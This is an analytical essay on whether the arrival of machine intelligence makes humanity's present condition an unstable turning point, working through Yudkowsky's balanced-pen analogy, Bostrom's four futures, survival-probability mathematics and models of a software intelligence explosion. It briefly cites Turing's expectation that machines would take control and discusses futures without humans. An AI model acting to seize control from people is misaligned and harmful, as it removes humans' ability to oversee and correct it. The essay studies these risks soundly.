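# The argument that the arrival of machine intelligence is an unstable turning point for humanity

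## What the argument says and what has to be checked

Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that humanity cannot stay in its present condition for much longer because machine intelligence is arriving. Once machines can do the work of improving machines, they say, civilization will end up in one of a few lasting states. Some of these are very good and one is extinction, and moving from one to another will be close to impossible. People's actions in the next few decades would then decide which state it is, and might matter more than anything people did before or will do later.

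The picture behind this is a ridge with the ground falling away on both sides. A walker can stand on the top for a while. But a stumble of a few centimetres decides which valley the walker ends up in, and there is no path back up from the bottom. The ridge seems to have no particular author. The nearest thing in print is a balance beam in Wait But Why (2015), a popular blog, where every species wobbles along until something knocks it off into extinction. (So far, by the blog's figure, 99.9% of species have fallen.)

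### Yudkowsky's pen

A more careful version is a few years older. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, closes with the thought that modern civilization "occupies an unstable state". Yudkowsky's nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the dangers of advanced AI. He thinks an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves AI and each gain makes the next one faster, would behave like a pen balanced on its tip. A perfectly upright pen may stay up, but if it leans at all, gravity pulls it further in that direction and the fall speeds up. He adds that a dead planet circling its star is stable too, and suggests that civilization must sooner or later wander into either an intelligence explosion or extinction.

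He does not offer this as a proof. He says that the logic has holes, and he points to two weak places himself.

Extinction is stable, because a dead planet stays dead, but it does not pull the world towards it. Yudkowsky notes the large gap between almost extinct and extinct, since a humanity cut down to a few thousand people could grow back. Wait But Why, reporting the philosopher Nick Bostrom, calls extinction an "attractor state", but the disagreement is mostly over the word. The blog pictures a species on a beam, where gusts of wind and passing asteroids can knock it off but the beam itself does not tilt. Whether there is a pull matters in practice. On a slope, a small error grows by itself, so catching it early matters more than almost anything else. With gusts, the danger adds up at whatever rate they arrive, and a species that survives one year is about as well placed the next.

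The argument's other weakness is that it leaves out motives. Unlike a pen about to fall, people (and perhaps machines) can see a danger and avoid it. Yudkowsky calls leaving out motives in this way the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, the mistake of reasoning from what a mind could do to what it will do without considering what it wants.

Even so, he suspects that "our alternatives boil down to becoming smarter or becoming extinct". He supports the extinction half by arguing that risk accumulates. A person who never aged would still die in an accident long before reaching a million years. He argues that our species is in the same position, and that it now has hydrogen bombs and will have worse. To last, it must reduce every such risk to nearly zero, and human institutions have never shown that kind of competence. He sees smarter minds as the way out, but he also thinks they are probably the most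 dangerous single risk, so trying to reach the good side of his ridge means risking a fall down the bad one.

### The terms

An equilibrium is a state that a system stays in as long as nothing disturbs it. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is in a stable equilibrium because it rolls back if nudged. A pen balanced on its tip is in an unstable equilibrium. It can stay there in principle, but any small disturbance grows until the pen falls. Discussions of the turning point tend to leave out a third case, neutral equilibrium, in which a marble on a flat table stays wherever a nudge leaves it.

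An attractor is a state that a system moves towards by itself from nearby states, as the marble moves to the bottom of the bowl. An end state is a condition that civilization is very unlikely to leave once it has entered it, whether or not civilization tends to move towards it. Extinction is an end state but, if Yudkowsky is right, not an attractor. End states and attractors are easy to confuse, and someone who confuses them can mistake evidence that a state would last for evidence that we are heading there.

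Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds humans in practically every field. An intelligence explosion would take the world quickly from AGI to superintelligence. Lock-in is an event after which an important feature of the long-run future, previously uncertain, is largely settled. The creation of a world government that could never fall would count, even if nobody died. The usual term for the worst cases is existential catastrophe, which also covers more than death. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), counts any outcome that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life "or permanently and drastically curtail" its potential.

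### How fast a pen falls

The pen is worth working through with numbers, because the word "unstable" does not tell you how much time there is.

Treat the pen as a uniform rod of length L = 15 cm, standing on a point that does not slip. While the tilt θ is small, the tilt accelerates in proportion to itself:

θ″ = k²θ, with k² = 3g/2L

Here g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. That gives k² = 98.1 and k ≈ 9.9 per second. The growing part of the solution is proportional to e^(kt), so every tenth of a second multiplies it by e^0.99, or about 2.7.

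Suppose the pen starts at rest, a tenth of a degree off vertical, and someone tries to stop it falling by pushing sideways at the top. The push has to overcome both the lean and the speed the pen has already picked up. The smallest push that can still stop the fall is half the pen's weight times (θ + θ′/k), where θ is the tilt in radians and θ′ is how fast the tilt is changing.

| Time | Tilt | Smallest push that still stops the fall, as a share of the pen's weight |
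|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.10° | 0.09% |
| 0.1 s | 0.15° | 0.23% |
| 0.2 s | 0.37° | 0.63% |
| 0.3 s | 0.98° | 1.7% |
| 0.4 s | 2.6° | 4.6% |
| 0.5 s | 7.1° | 12% |

The pen tilts slowly at first because it starts from rest, but the push needed to save it grows by the full factor of 2.7 from the first moment. If the rescuer can push with at most one hundredth of the pen's weight, the pen can no longer be saved after about a quarter of a second, when it leans by less than 0.6° and still looks upright.

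Pushing harder also gains very little time. A rescuer who can push the pen ten times as hard can wait only 0.23 seconds longer, and halving the starting lean adds only 0.07 seconds. When a problem grows in proportion to its own size, each doubling of effort allows the same short extra delay, so acting early matters more than acting with greater force. The claim that the coming decades are special amounts to this, and it holds only if the assumption about growth does. The pen example can't show whether AI research follows any equation of this kind, which has to be checked by studying AI research itself.

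### What the picture leaves out

An unstable system can be kept from falling if the people steering it notice and correct errors faster than the errors grow. Most people can balance a broom on an open palm, but hardly anyone can balance a pen, because its lean grows faster. Both are equally unstable in the textbook sense. The lean of a 1.5-metre broomstick takes about 0.32 seconds to grow 2.7-fold. A human reaction takes roughly a fifth of a second, and in that time the broom's lean almost doubles while the pen's grows sevenfold. For civilization, we therefore have to compare the pace of AI progress with the pace at which laboratories and governments act, and ask whether those institutions are all pushing the same way.

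The picture also allows too few outcomes, because "becoming smarter" covers many different futures. In a short 2007 talk that also uses the pen, Yudkowsky says that the effect on the world depends on exactly what kind of minds go through the tipping point, and that all human minds fill one small dot in the space of possible minds. Some of the futures in which intelligence soars have no humans in them. For people alive today, then, the most important distinction is between smarter futures with humans and smarter futures without them, which the choice between smarter and extinct does not capture. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* divides the possibilities differently, into four families (extinction, recurrent collapse, a plateau and a posthuman condition).

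*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but it also described what the world would look like if it never came. Hardware would level off because nobody could automate the design work needed to improve it. People would have some very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up". This would probably seem like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. A small lead would stay small, so the situation would not be unstable.

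A last difficulty is that a pen balanced on its tip soon falls, but Yudkowsky himself writes that the upper bound on intelligence has held for tens of thousands of years. His account of the mechanism suggests that our position has been stable, is gradually becoming less so, and will at some point become unstable. The feedback starts only when technology can improve intelligence, and until then smarter people do not produce smarter successors at any significant speed. I think most readers would find this easier to believe than the claim that our position was always precarious, but somebody then has to say when it becomes unstable.

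### Where the idea came from

The idea is about as old as the computer. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, cites Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and at some stage to take control. The word "singularity" goes back to Ulam's (1958) obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, which recalls a conversation between the two men about ever faster technical change that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Later writers credit the phrase to von Neumann, though Ulam does not say which of them used it. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, supplied the mechanism. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses humans at all such activities could design better machines than humans can, and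 those could design better ones still. Yet Good opened by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine *early*. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, first wrote about the singularity in January 1983, according to Vinge's own bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction*, and added a case for acting in a 1993 essay. Vinge thought nobody could prevent the event, but compared it to an avalanche, which small things can set off. People are free to arrange the starting conditions, he wrote, though it may not be clear what the right nudge is.

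Good thought it more likely than not that the machine would exist before 2000, and it did not. Ulam mentions that von Neumann considered a calamity soon after the Second World War extremely likely, and wonders whether an over-formal use of game theory misled him. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open. These dates don't bear on whether the proposed mechanism is sound, but they do show that very able people have wrongly believed a turning point was imminent. Confidence alone is therefore weak evidence that one is imminent now.

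### The claims to test

Taken apart, the argument makes six claims, and any of them could be false while others are true.

1. The present cannot last. Humanity will leave its current condition, through competition, choice or accident. If this is false, then waiting is a real option and there is no deadline.
2. Small differences grow. A slight early lead, or a slight early mistake, becomes a large one by itself. If this is false, latecomers can catch up, and people can repair mistakes when they notice them.
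3. The end states endure. Yudkowsky gives one reason to think so: a mind that can rewrite itself will tend to keep its goals, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. If the claim is false, the results of the transition wash out over time, as those of most past revolutions have.
4. The outcome is still open, and people can foresee which actions push it which way. If this is false, effort changes nothing, or changes things at random.
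5. The time is now. If the decisive period lies centuries off, the sensible course is to leave later generations richer and better informed.
6. The stakes are as high as the argument says. If the end states differ only modestly in value, AI is one large policy problem among several.

The conclusion, that what people do in the coming decades decides the long-run future and deserves priority for that reason, needs nearly all of these claims. It can partly do without the claim that small differences grow. If only large, deliberate efforts can change the outcome, the coming decades could still be decisive for governments and big companies, but much less so for a researcher with a good idea or a small charity. Without any one of the other five claims, the conclusion either fails or shrinks to something that few people would dispute. For example, an outcome that is open, imminent and enormous but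 lasts only fifty years is serious but doesn't decide the long-run future, and if the outcome is permanent and imminent but already settled, nothing people do can change it.

All six claims together are less likely to be true than any one of them. Someone who gives each claim a probability of 90%, assuming the earlier claims are true, should give all six together a probability of 0.9⁶, or about 53%. At 80% each the figure is 26%, and at 95% it is 74%. The same method can make any conclusion look unlikely if someone splits it into many steps and gives each a modest probability. Each claim has to be judged on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, because the six are not independent. If small leads in AI grow quickly, for example, that is also a reason to think that the present cannot last, since nobody can then risk standing still. Estimating those two claims separately and multiplying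 the results gives too low a probability.

However, the faster a small difference grows, the more an early push can achieve and the less time anyone has to find out which push is the right one. Vinge's avalanche metaphor has the same problem, because someone who can start an avalanche with a pebble usually cannot predict where it will go. An advocate who argues that growth will be very fast, in order to show that the stakes are urgent, therefore weakens the case that anybody can steer the outcome.

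## Can humanity stay in its present condition?

Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (drafted in 2007, published in 2009) makes the fullest case that humanity cannot stay as it is. It describes four families of futures. In two of them, people go on living more or less as they do now, either because technology levels off (plateau) or because civilization repeatedly falls and rebuilds (recurrent collapse). Bostrom argues that both become less plausible the further ahead one looks, which leaves the other two, extinction and posthumanity.

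He defines the human condition as a range of technological development. A world has passed the upper end of that range and become posthuman if it meets any one of several criteria. It could have more than a trillion people, a life expectancy above 500 years, or a large share of people whose minds far exceed the best of today's. Most people could have near-complete control over what they see, hear and feel, or psychological suffering could nearly disappear. Any other change as large as these would also count. The human range is a small part of all possible levels of development, so staying within it forever begins to look odd.

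The strip is thin, but humans have already spent some 200,000 years in it, if hunting and gathering counts. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for only about two centuries. "The present condition" could mean either period, and Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, concede that the idea of a status quo is similarly fuzzy. It could mean that the state of the world continues, that its trends continue, or that the trends keep changing as they have been changing. So evidence that economic growth must end is not, by itself, evidence that the human condition must end.

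Rising above the present human condition also need not determine what happens afterwards. Bostrom mentions that someone who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live for about a thousand years on average. A world with that medicine would count as posthuman, but it could still develop in almost any direction, and he allows that it might even return to the present condition. So if his argument succeeds completely, it shows that humanity will leave its present condition, but a further argument is needed to show that what comes next is permanent.

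### The case against a plateau

Bostrom finds a plateau at today's level implausible because humanity would have to reach its final form just when change is fastest. In 2007, he calculated that if the world economy kept growing at the pace of the previous half-century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost fifty times richer by 2100. A plateau at a somewhat higher level is easier to imagine, and he asks what could cause it.

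As far as anyone knows, physical law does not forbid the posthuman conditions Bostrom lists, so it could not keep humanity in its present condition. Technical difficulty is a more plausible obstacle, but a large number of hard steps would only delay progress. To stop progress for good, the obstacle would have to be one that nobody can break into steps, such as a system so complex and so intolerant of error that its builders can neither proceed by trial and error nor test the parts separately. There is some reason to think such systems exist. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that safety devices often backfire because they add complexity, and with it new ways to fail. Bostrom answers that a barrier of this kind would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and every other route at once.

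Bostrom bases this answer on what he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture: if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He grants that it could be false, for instance if some possible technology is so hard that even endless effort would not produce it. The conjecture is only about what happens eventually, and Bostrom says he is not concerned with timescales at this point in the argument.

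That leaves the possibility that humanity decides to stop. Bostrom sets out four things that a believer in permanent relinquishment has to explain:

- how enough people come to oppose a process that now looks inexorable;
- how the decision takes hold everywhere, so that no country and no underground movement carries on;
- how it survives for tens of thousands of years without anyone overturning it;
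- how all this happens without methods, such as mind control or total surveillance, that would themselves change the human condition beyond recognition.

The fourth is the most awkward, because the obvious ways of meeting the second and third conflict with it. Yet Bostrom concedes that a very stable political system, with much greater powers of surveillance, might hold a plateau for longer than any cycle of collapse could last. His earlier *Existential Risks* describes a religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and makes its government proof against revolt. He classes this as an existential catastrophe, although people live on. A plateau of that kind is a poor example of humanity staying in its present condition, because it would be an end state in its own right and the people who imposed it would have decided the long-run future.

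Bostrom's conditions concern a permanent agreement, so they don't apply to proposals to slow AI development for ten or thirty years, which need an agreement only for that long.

### Collapse and recovery

Every collapse in the historical record was local, and other societies carried on where the fallen ones had stopped. For a global cycle of collapse and recovery to repeat forever, its cause would have to bring down every advanced civilization despite all attempts to counteract it, yet never kill everyone. Bostrom thinks this would take a carefully calibrated mechanism, and that even this would fail in the long run, because each cycle brings some chance that civilization dies out or reaches the posthuman level. Unless that chance shrinks towards zero fast enough, "with probability one the pattern will eventually be broken".

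An exit that has probability one can still take a long time. Suppose each cycle of collapse and rebuilding lasts 2,000 years and has a 5% chance of being the last. The chance of an exit reaches one half after about fourteen cycles, or 28,000 years.

Civilization might also collapse once and never recover. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a collapse that people could survive but never rebuild from. He was less sure in 2002, when he pointed out that we may have used up the coal, oil and minerals that a primitive society could easily reach. Baum and colleagues also question whether survivors would rebuild, because people with roughly our mental abilities have lived through about three warm periods between ice ages, and farming took hold in only one. They call these data too sparse for a reliable conclusion, and survivors would have seeds and libraries that the first farmers lacked. A small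 population of foragers could remain inside Bostrom's band for a very long time, but that would not preserve our present condition. Baum and colleagues doubt that such a population could go thousands or millions of years without a fatal disaster.

### How fast the danger must shrink

The mathematics behind "probability one" is short. Let p₁ be the chance that humanity leaves the band during the first century, p₂ the chance that it leaves during the second if it is still there, and so on. The chance of still being in the band after n centuries is

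P(n) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If every p is below 1, this product tends to zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is infinite. Since 1 − p is never larger than e^(−p), the product is never larger than e^(−sum), so an infinite sum drives it to zero. Conversely, 1 − p is at least 4^(−p) whenever p is at most a half. If all the p's are that small and the sum is finite, the product never falls below 4^(−sum), which is above zero. A few larger p's at the start only multiply the product by a fixed positive number.

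*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) applies the same product to anything that has to last, from a hard drive to a civilization, and concludes that the yearly chance of survival has to keep rising towards certainty. Any constant risk of losing everything at once, however small, reduces the chance of lasting for ever to zero.

Three examples show how much humanity's chance of staying in its present condition depends on how quickly the risk of leaving it falls. In the first, the risk is 0.1% every year. In the other two, it is 10% in the first century and then declines. In one of these, the risk is 10% divided by the number of the century (5% in the second century, 3.3% in the third). In the other, it halves every century.

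| Chance of still being in the band after | 0.1% every year | 10% divided by the number of the century | 10%, halving every century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 centuries | 74% | 83% | 83% |
| 10 centuries | 37% | 74% | 81% |
| 100 centuries | 0.005% | 59% | 81% |
| 1,000 centuries | practically 0 | 47% | 81% |
| For ever | 0 | 0 | 81% |

If the risk starts at 10% per century and halves every century, humanity has about a four in five chance of staying in the band forever. Eubanks points out that when a risk shrinks by a constant factor each period, its sum over all time equals a fixed number of periods at the starting level, which he calls the years at risk. For halving, that number is two, so the total risk is about the same as two centuries at 10%, which gives an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of staying in the band.

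Even if humanity's present condition cannot last forever, it could last a very long time. In the middle column, the risks add up to infinity, though only just, so humanity is certain to leave that condition eventually. But it has nearly even odds of still being there after 100,000 years. The three schedules give almost the same figures for the first century, so a hundred years of observation would hardly help anyone tell which is true.

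### Does the danger fall?

There are reasons to expect the danger to decline. People learn from near misses, and a rich society will give up more consumption to be safe. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) also shows that when a hazard is constant but its size is unknown, each year of survival is evidence that it is small. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to 1%. The average is 0.5%, and at exactly that risk the chance of surviving a thousand years would be about 0.7%. Averaged over the whole range, however, the chance is 10%, because survival is much more likely if the risk is near zero. An observer still alive after those thousand years should estimate the risk at about 0.1% a year, even though the actual risk has not changed.

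Even with this kind of learning, the present condition would not last forever, because the estimated risk after t years approaches 1/t, and the sum of 1/t over all years is infinite. In Ord's model, something that has lasted a given time has about an even chance of lasting that long again, and roughly one chance in ten of reaching ten times its age. That would give a growing industrial economy, now about two centuries old, even odds of lasting two more centuries, and the human species even odds of lasting some 200,000 more years. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what is supposed to last.

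Humanity's survival so far is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom warned against inferring resilience from it. Even if nearly all planets with life lost it before intelligence evolved, any intelligent beings looking back on their history would be on a planet where life had survived.

The yearly risk of catastrophe can also rise. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a world in which a number of actors each have a small yearly chance of using a technology that ends civilization. Suppose that, with a constant number of actors, such a civilization has even odds of lasting 600 years. If the number of actors instead grows by 1% a year, it has even odds of lasting only about 190 years. By then there are more than six times as many actors as at the start, so the same cumulative risk builds up in about a third of the time.

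The hopeful reply also has a subtler problem, because p covers every way out of the band. For the present condition to last, the yearly chances of extinction and of a breakthrough must both fall quickly, but much of the knowledge that lowers the first raises the second. Better biology, for example, helps to stop pandemics and also to extend life. Eubanks argues that a single system with no spare copies can survive indefinitely only by getting ever better at predicting its surroundings, which means becoming smarter. This is close to Yudkowsky's choice between becoming smarter and becoming extinct. These arguments do not quite prove that the present condition cannot last, since treaties and good habits can reduce danger without new technology. But anyone who hopes that learning will preserve it has to explain why people would learn so much about safety without also learning much about everything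 else.

### The limits of growth

A different argument, made by Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, in the 2021 essay *This Can't Go On*, starts from economic growth. He assumes that output grows by 2% a year, doubling about every 35 years. He calculates that after 8,200 years the economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time without travelling faster than light, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. He also cites a calculation that growth would reach the limits of energy sooner. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would match the output of all the stars in the galaxy within about 2,500 years.

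He concludes that growth will slow to a stop, speed up until it hits the limits, or end in a collapse. The conclusion barely depends on the exact growth rate, because even at 1% a year the atoms would run out after about 16,000 years.

Economists often object that value can grow without using more materials, since a better song uses no more atoms than a worse one. Karnofsky addresses this objection in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and imagines a galaxy in which every atom is a person living a whole year of such seconds. Growth of 2% a year would reach that total in 9,150 years, and 1,200 years later the economy would have to be some 20 billion times more valuable again. He admits that this does not prove such growth impossible. An economy that large would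 still be far outside anything we could call our present condition, so that condition ends whether growth stops or continues to those levels.

### Could growth simply fade?

One of Karnofsky's outcomes is that growth slows down gently, which is consistent with his arithmetic. If the growth rate starts at 2% and shrinks by a hundredth of itself every year, the economy levels off at a little over seven times its present size. Such a world would be rich by our standards and could be entirely human. Karnofsky doubts that this is the most likely future, because growth has sped up over the long run of history, and a curve that the economist David Roodman fitted to that history reaches infinity within this century. But he notes an open debate about whether Roodman's curve has the right shape. Bostrom also remarked in 2002 that progress has stood still or gone backwards for long periods in many places,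 and that it may be less inevitable than it seems.

A stagnant world would still face background risk, which accumulates every year the world stays in the same condition. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) treat the yearly hazard as depending only on the level of technology, and show that long-run survival is possible only if the hazard summed over all time is finite. A world that stops at a level of technology where the hazard is above zero will therefore eventually suffer a catastrophe. They imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one standoff would presumably end in disaster. In the newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that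 minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

This is a serious objection to the view that stagnation is safe, but it assumes that the risk stays constant if technology does. Countries can reduce the risk without inventing anything, for example by scrapping warheads. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge, stopping development also avoids the risks that come from new experiments.

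Falling birth rates could also lead to stagnation. New ideas come from people, so fewer people should mean fewer ideas, and if good ideas also get harder to find, progress could fade before it reaches the top of Bostrom's band. *Can Humanity Escape the Earth?*, a paper on how population and technology drive each other, considers whether humanity might settle into a stagnant equilibrium on one planet and argues that the Earth is probably just large enough for people to avoid this.

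Like a steadily shrinking risk, a steadily shrinking population adds up to a finite total over time. If the population falls by 0.5% a year forever, all future years of human life add up to only 200 for each person alive today. Future human research is then finite too, and equals two centuries of research at today's level if the share of researchers stays the same. Steady decline would not keep humanity in its present condition, either. A population of eight billion falling by 0.5% a year would reach 40,000 after about 2,400 years, which is the highest estimate Baum and colleagues report for the smallest population that can sustain itself. A stagnant world could last only if birth rates recovered and then stayed near replacement more or less indefinitely.

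The argument from population also assumes that research needs human researchers. In Karnofsky's account, explosive growth would come from digital people or advanced AI adding to the number of minds at work. If machines can do research, a fall in births need not slow it. Population decline is therefore a reason to expect stagnation mainly for people who already doubt that machines will be able to do research.

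### From "not for ever" to "not for long"

Bostrom and Karnofsky make it very hard to believe that humanity's present condition will last for a million years. The turning-point argument needs the much stronger claim that it will end soon enough to matter to people alive today. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky reports that the natural reaction to his calculation is to say that the problem can wait a few thousand years. He replies that he tries to see events as an observer billions of years old would, and that far more people may live in the distant future than in the next few generations. This is a reason to care about long spans of time, but it does not show that growth will end any sooner, and he accepts that the present pattern could maybe last another few thousand years.

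The argument is missing an estimate of the chance per year that humanity will leave its present condition in the near future. That chance would have to average about 2.3% for an exit within thirty years to be as likely as not, or about 0.7% for an exit within a century. A constant chance of 0.1% a year makes an exit almost certain within ten thousand years, but gives only a 3% chance of one in the next thirty.

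General considerations do not support a figure close to 2.3%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that puts the natural risk of extinction below one in 870,000 a year. At that rate, if nothing else could end the human condition, it would have even odds of lasting another 600,000 years. Bostrom reports that the philosopher John Leslie gives humanity a 30% chance of failing to survive the next five centuries. Spread evenly, that is 0.07% a year, or about 2% over thirty years. Bostrom also warns that people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them.

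Baum and colleagues think some major transformation is likely relatively soon, because technology and society are changing fast and because farming and industry transformed the world before. But two such transformations in about ten thousand years give a simple average rate of 0.02% a year, or 0.6% over thirty years. The gap between transformations has been shrinking, which could mean the rate is now higher, but two events are very little to fit a trend to.

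A high estimate of the chance that humanity will leave its present condition in the coming decades therefore has to rest on machine intelligence, and in particular on some mechanism that would sharply raise that chance once AI can improve AI. Bostrom writes that believers in a singularity usually hold both that the leap to posthumanity will be sudden and that it will come within a few decades, but that these claims are logically distinct. He adds that feedback from AI improving AI does not alone guarantee a sudden leap, because researchers tend to make the easy improvements first. For the leap to be sudden, intelligence would have to grow faster than the difficulty of improving it further.

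## Does a small lead in machine intelligence grow by itself?

A single number, r, expresses much the same condition that Bostrom set for a sudden leap. If r is above 1, AI that improves AI does so faster and faster, and an early lead widens. If r is below 1, the feedback weakens over time and followers close the gap. Nobody has measured r for AI research well enough to know whether it is above 1. Measurements from AI companies in the autumn of 2026 show AI speeding up the research a great deal, but that could happen with r above or below 1.

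In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe how AI could improve AI by writing better software, designing better chips or building more chips. The software route is the natural one to test first because it needs no factories. A company can run a better algorithm on the machines it already owns.

### A model with one unknown

Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. Let R be all the research effort that anyone has ever put into it. Suppose that

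A = R^r

Doubling the total effort R then multiplies quality by 2^r, which is about 2.3 if r is 1.2 and about 1.7 if r is 0.8. The formula already allows for ideas getting harder to find, since each doubling of R takes as much work as everything before it.

While people do the research, R grows about as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as good does twice as much research per year:

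dR/dt = cA = cR^r

Here c is a constant. Dividing by R gives the growth rate of total effort, cR^(r−1). As R grows, this rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1. It follows that each doubling of quality takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before, which is about 11% less time for r = 1.2 and about 19% more for r = 0.8.

If the first doubling takes six months and r is 1.2, each later doubling takes about 0.891 times as long as the one before, so they take 6 months, 5.3, 4.8 and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 6/(1 − 0.891), or about 55 months. No real quantity can become infinite, so the model must break down before then, but it still helps show how long the three cases take to separate.

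| Months after AI takes over the research | Quality if r = 0.8 | Quality if r = 1 | Quality if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 3.6 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 24 | 9.5 | 16 | 31 |
| 36 | 21 | 64 | 590 |
| 48 | 40 | 256 | about 240,000 |

After one year, the values in the three columns are too close for an outsider with noisy measurements to tell apart, but after three years the value in the last column is 28 times that in the first.

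The same equations show what happens to a three-month lead when two developers have identical chips and identical r, and neither learns anything from the other.

| Months after the leader starts | Leader's quality ÷ follower's, r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.44 | 1.41 | 1.40 |
| 24 | 1.25 | 1.41 | 1.74 |
| 36 | 1.20 | 1.41 | 2.4 |
| 48 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 8.5 |

The falling pen belongs in the middle column. If one pen starts out leaning twice as far as another, it keeps leaning twice as far, although the gap in degrees grows. The ratio between leader and follower grows only if r is above 1, and even then it barely grows for the first two years.

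This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that neither developer learns from the other. In practice a follower hires the leader's staff, reads its papers and studies its products, and may own more chips. If enough knowledge leaks, a lead can shrink even while progress accelerates across the field. So r above 1 would produce the acceleration that the turning-point argument describes, but the claim that small differences grow also requires the leader to keep secrets.

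### Where the estimates come from

AI has never done all the research in any field, so people who estimate r look at research by humans. They compare how fast total research effort grew with how fast the software improved. When both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of the software's performance divided by the growth rate of effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applied methods of this kind to the chess program Stockfish, among other cases, and got an r of about 0.8. Estimates for other kinds of software are higher, some of them well above 1.

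Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reviewed this sort of evidence for Forethought, a research organisation, and judged that returns could well be high enough for the process to accelerate. Davidson and Houlden, also writing for Forethought in 2025, then asked how fast and how large such an explosion would be. They ran a simulation many times over, drawing three unknowns at random from wide ranges:

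- how much faster software progress becomes when AI first takes over the research (2 to 32 times);
- r itself (0.4 to 3.6);
- how far software can still improve before it hits its limits (a factor of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶).

They estimated about a 60% chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years into one. A "year of progress" here means a year at recent rates, including gains from both more chips and better software.

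Their range for r gives equal ratios equal weight, so its midpoint is 1.2 and about 58% of it lies above 1. At the bottom of the range, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and the process fades almost at once. At the top, starting from a six-month doubling, the idealised model reaches its limit in about 15 months. A range this wide fairly reflects the evidence, but the 60% depends heavily on where they set its ends.

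The limits are even less certain. Davidson estimated them by interviewing people about how AI could become more efficient than the human brain and how large they guessed the gains would be, and he calls the results especially speculative. When a critic said that the range was too narrow, he agreed that a wider one would be reasonable. The limits mostly determine how powerful the AI is at the end, and they matter less for timing. With r = 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, software would become a million times better after about 49 months, and 10¹⁶ times better about five months later.

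### Harder ideas

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) is probably the most careful statement of the sceptical case. Thorstad argues that the prediction of an intelligence explosion depends on very fast growth continuing for a long time, and that growth should slow because good ideas get harder to find, some step in the process usually becomes a bottleneck, and physical resources run short. He also points out that exponentially better hardware has tended to produce only roughly linear gains in performance, for instance in chess and weather forecasting.

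Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. It found that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took 18 times as much research effort by 2014 as in the early 1970s. But transistor counts grew at about 35% a year while effort grew at about 6.7% a year, so r in the model was about 5. On these numbers, progress would have accelerated sharply if transistors had been doing the research. Because r can be far above 1 even when ideas get much harder to find, the fact that they do get harder does very little to settle whether an explosion would happen.

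Transistors did not do the research, though, and Thorstad's point about linear gains applies to the step where software does. The model assumes that software twice as good does twice as much research. If it does only 1.4 times as much, the feedback is much weaker.

### Chips, experiments and slow tasks

One reason doubling the labour may less than double research effort is that AI researchers have to run experiments, and experiments need chips. Suppose that effort is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power. With the stock of chips fixed, doubling the labour then multiplies effort by only 1.4. The equation becomes dR/dt = cR^(r/2), and progress accelerates only if r is above 2. At the central estimate of r = 1.2, which implied acceleration without this assumption, progress would slow, with each doubling taking 26% longer than the last.

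That calculation applies to an r that counts labour and chips together as research effort. It also assumes a particular trade-off between the two, which is in doubt. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how easily one can replace the other. Labour replaced computing power easily in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in a version that accounted for the growing size of experiments near the frontier. The data cover only four companies over about ten years, and this one reasonable change reverses the result.

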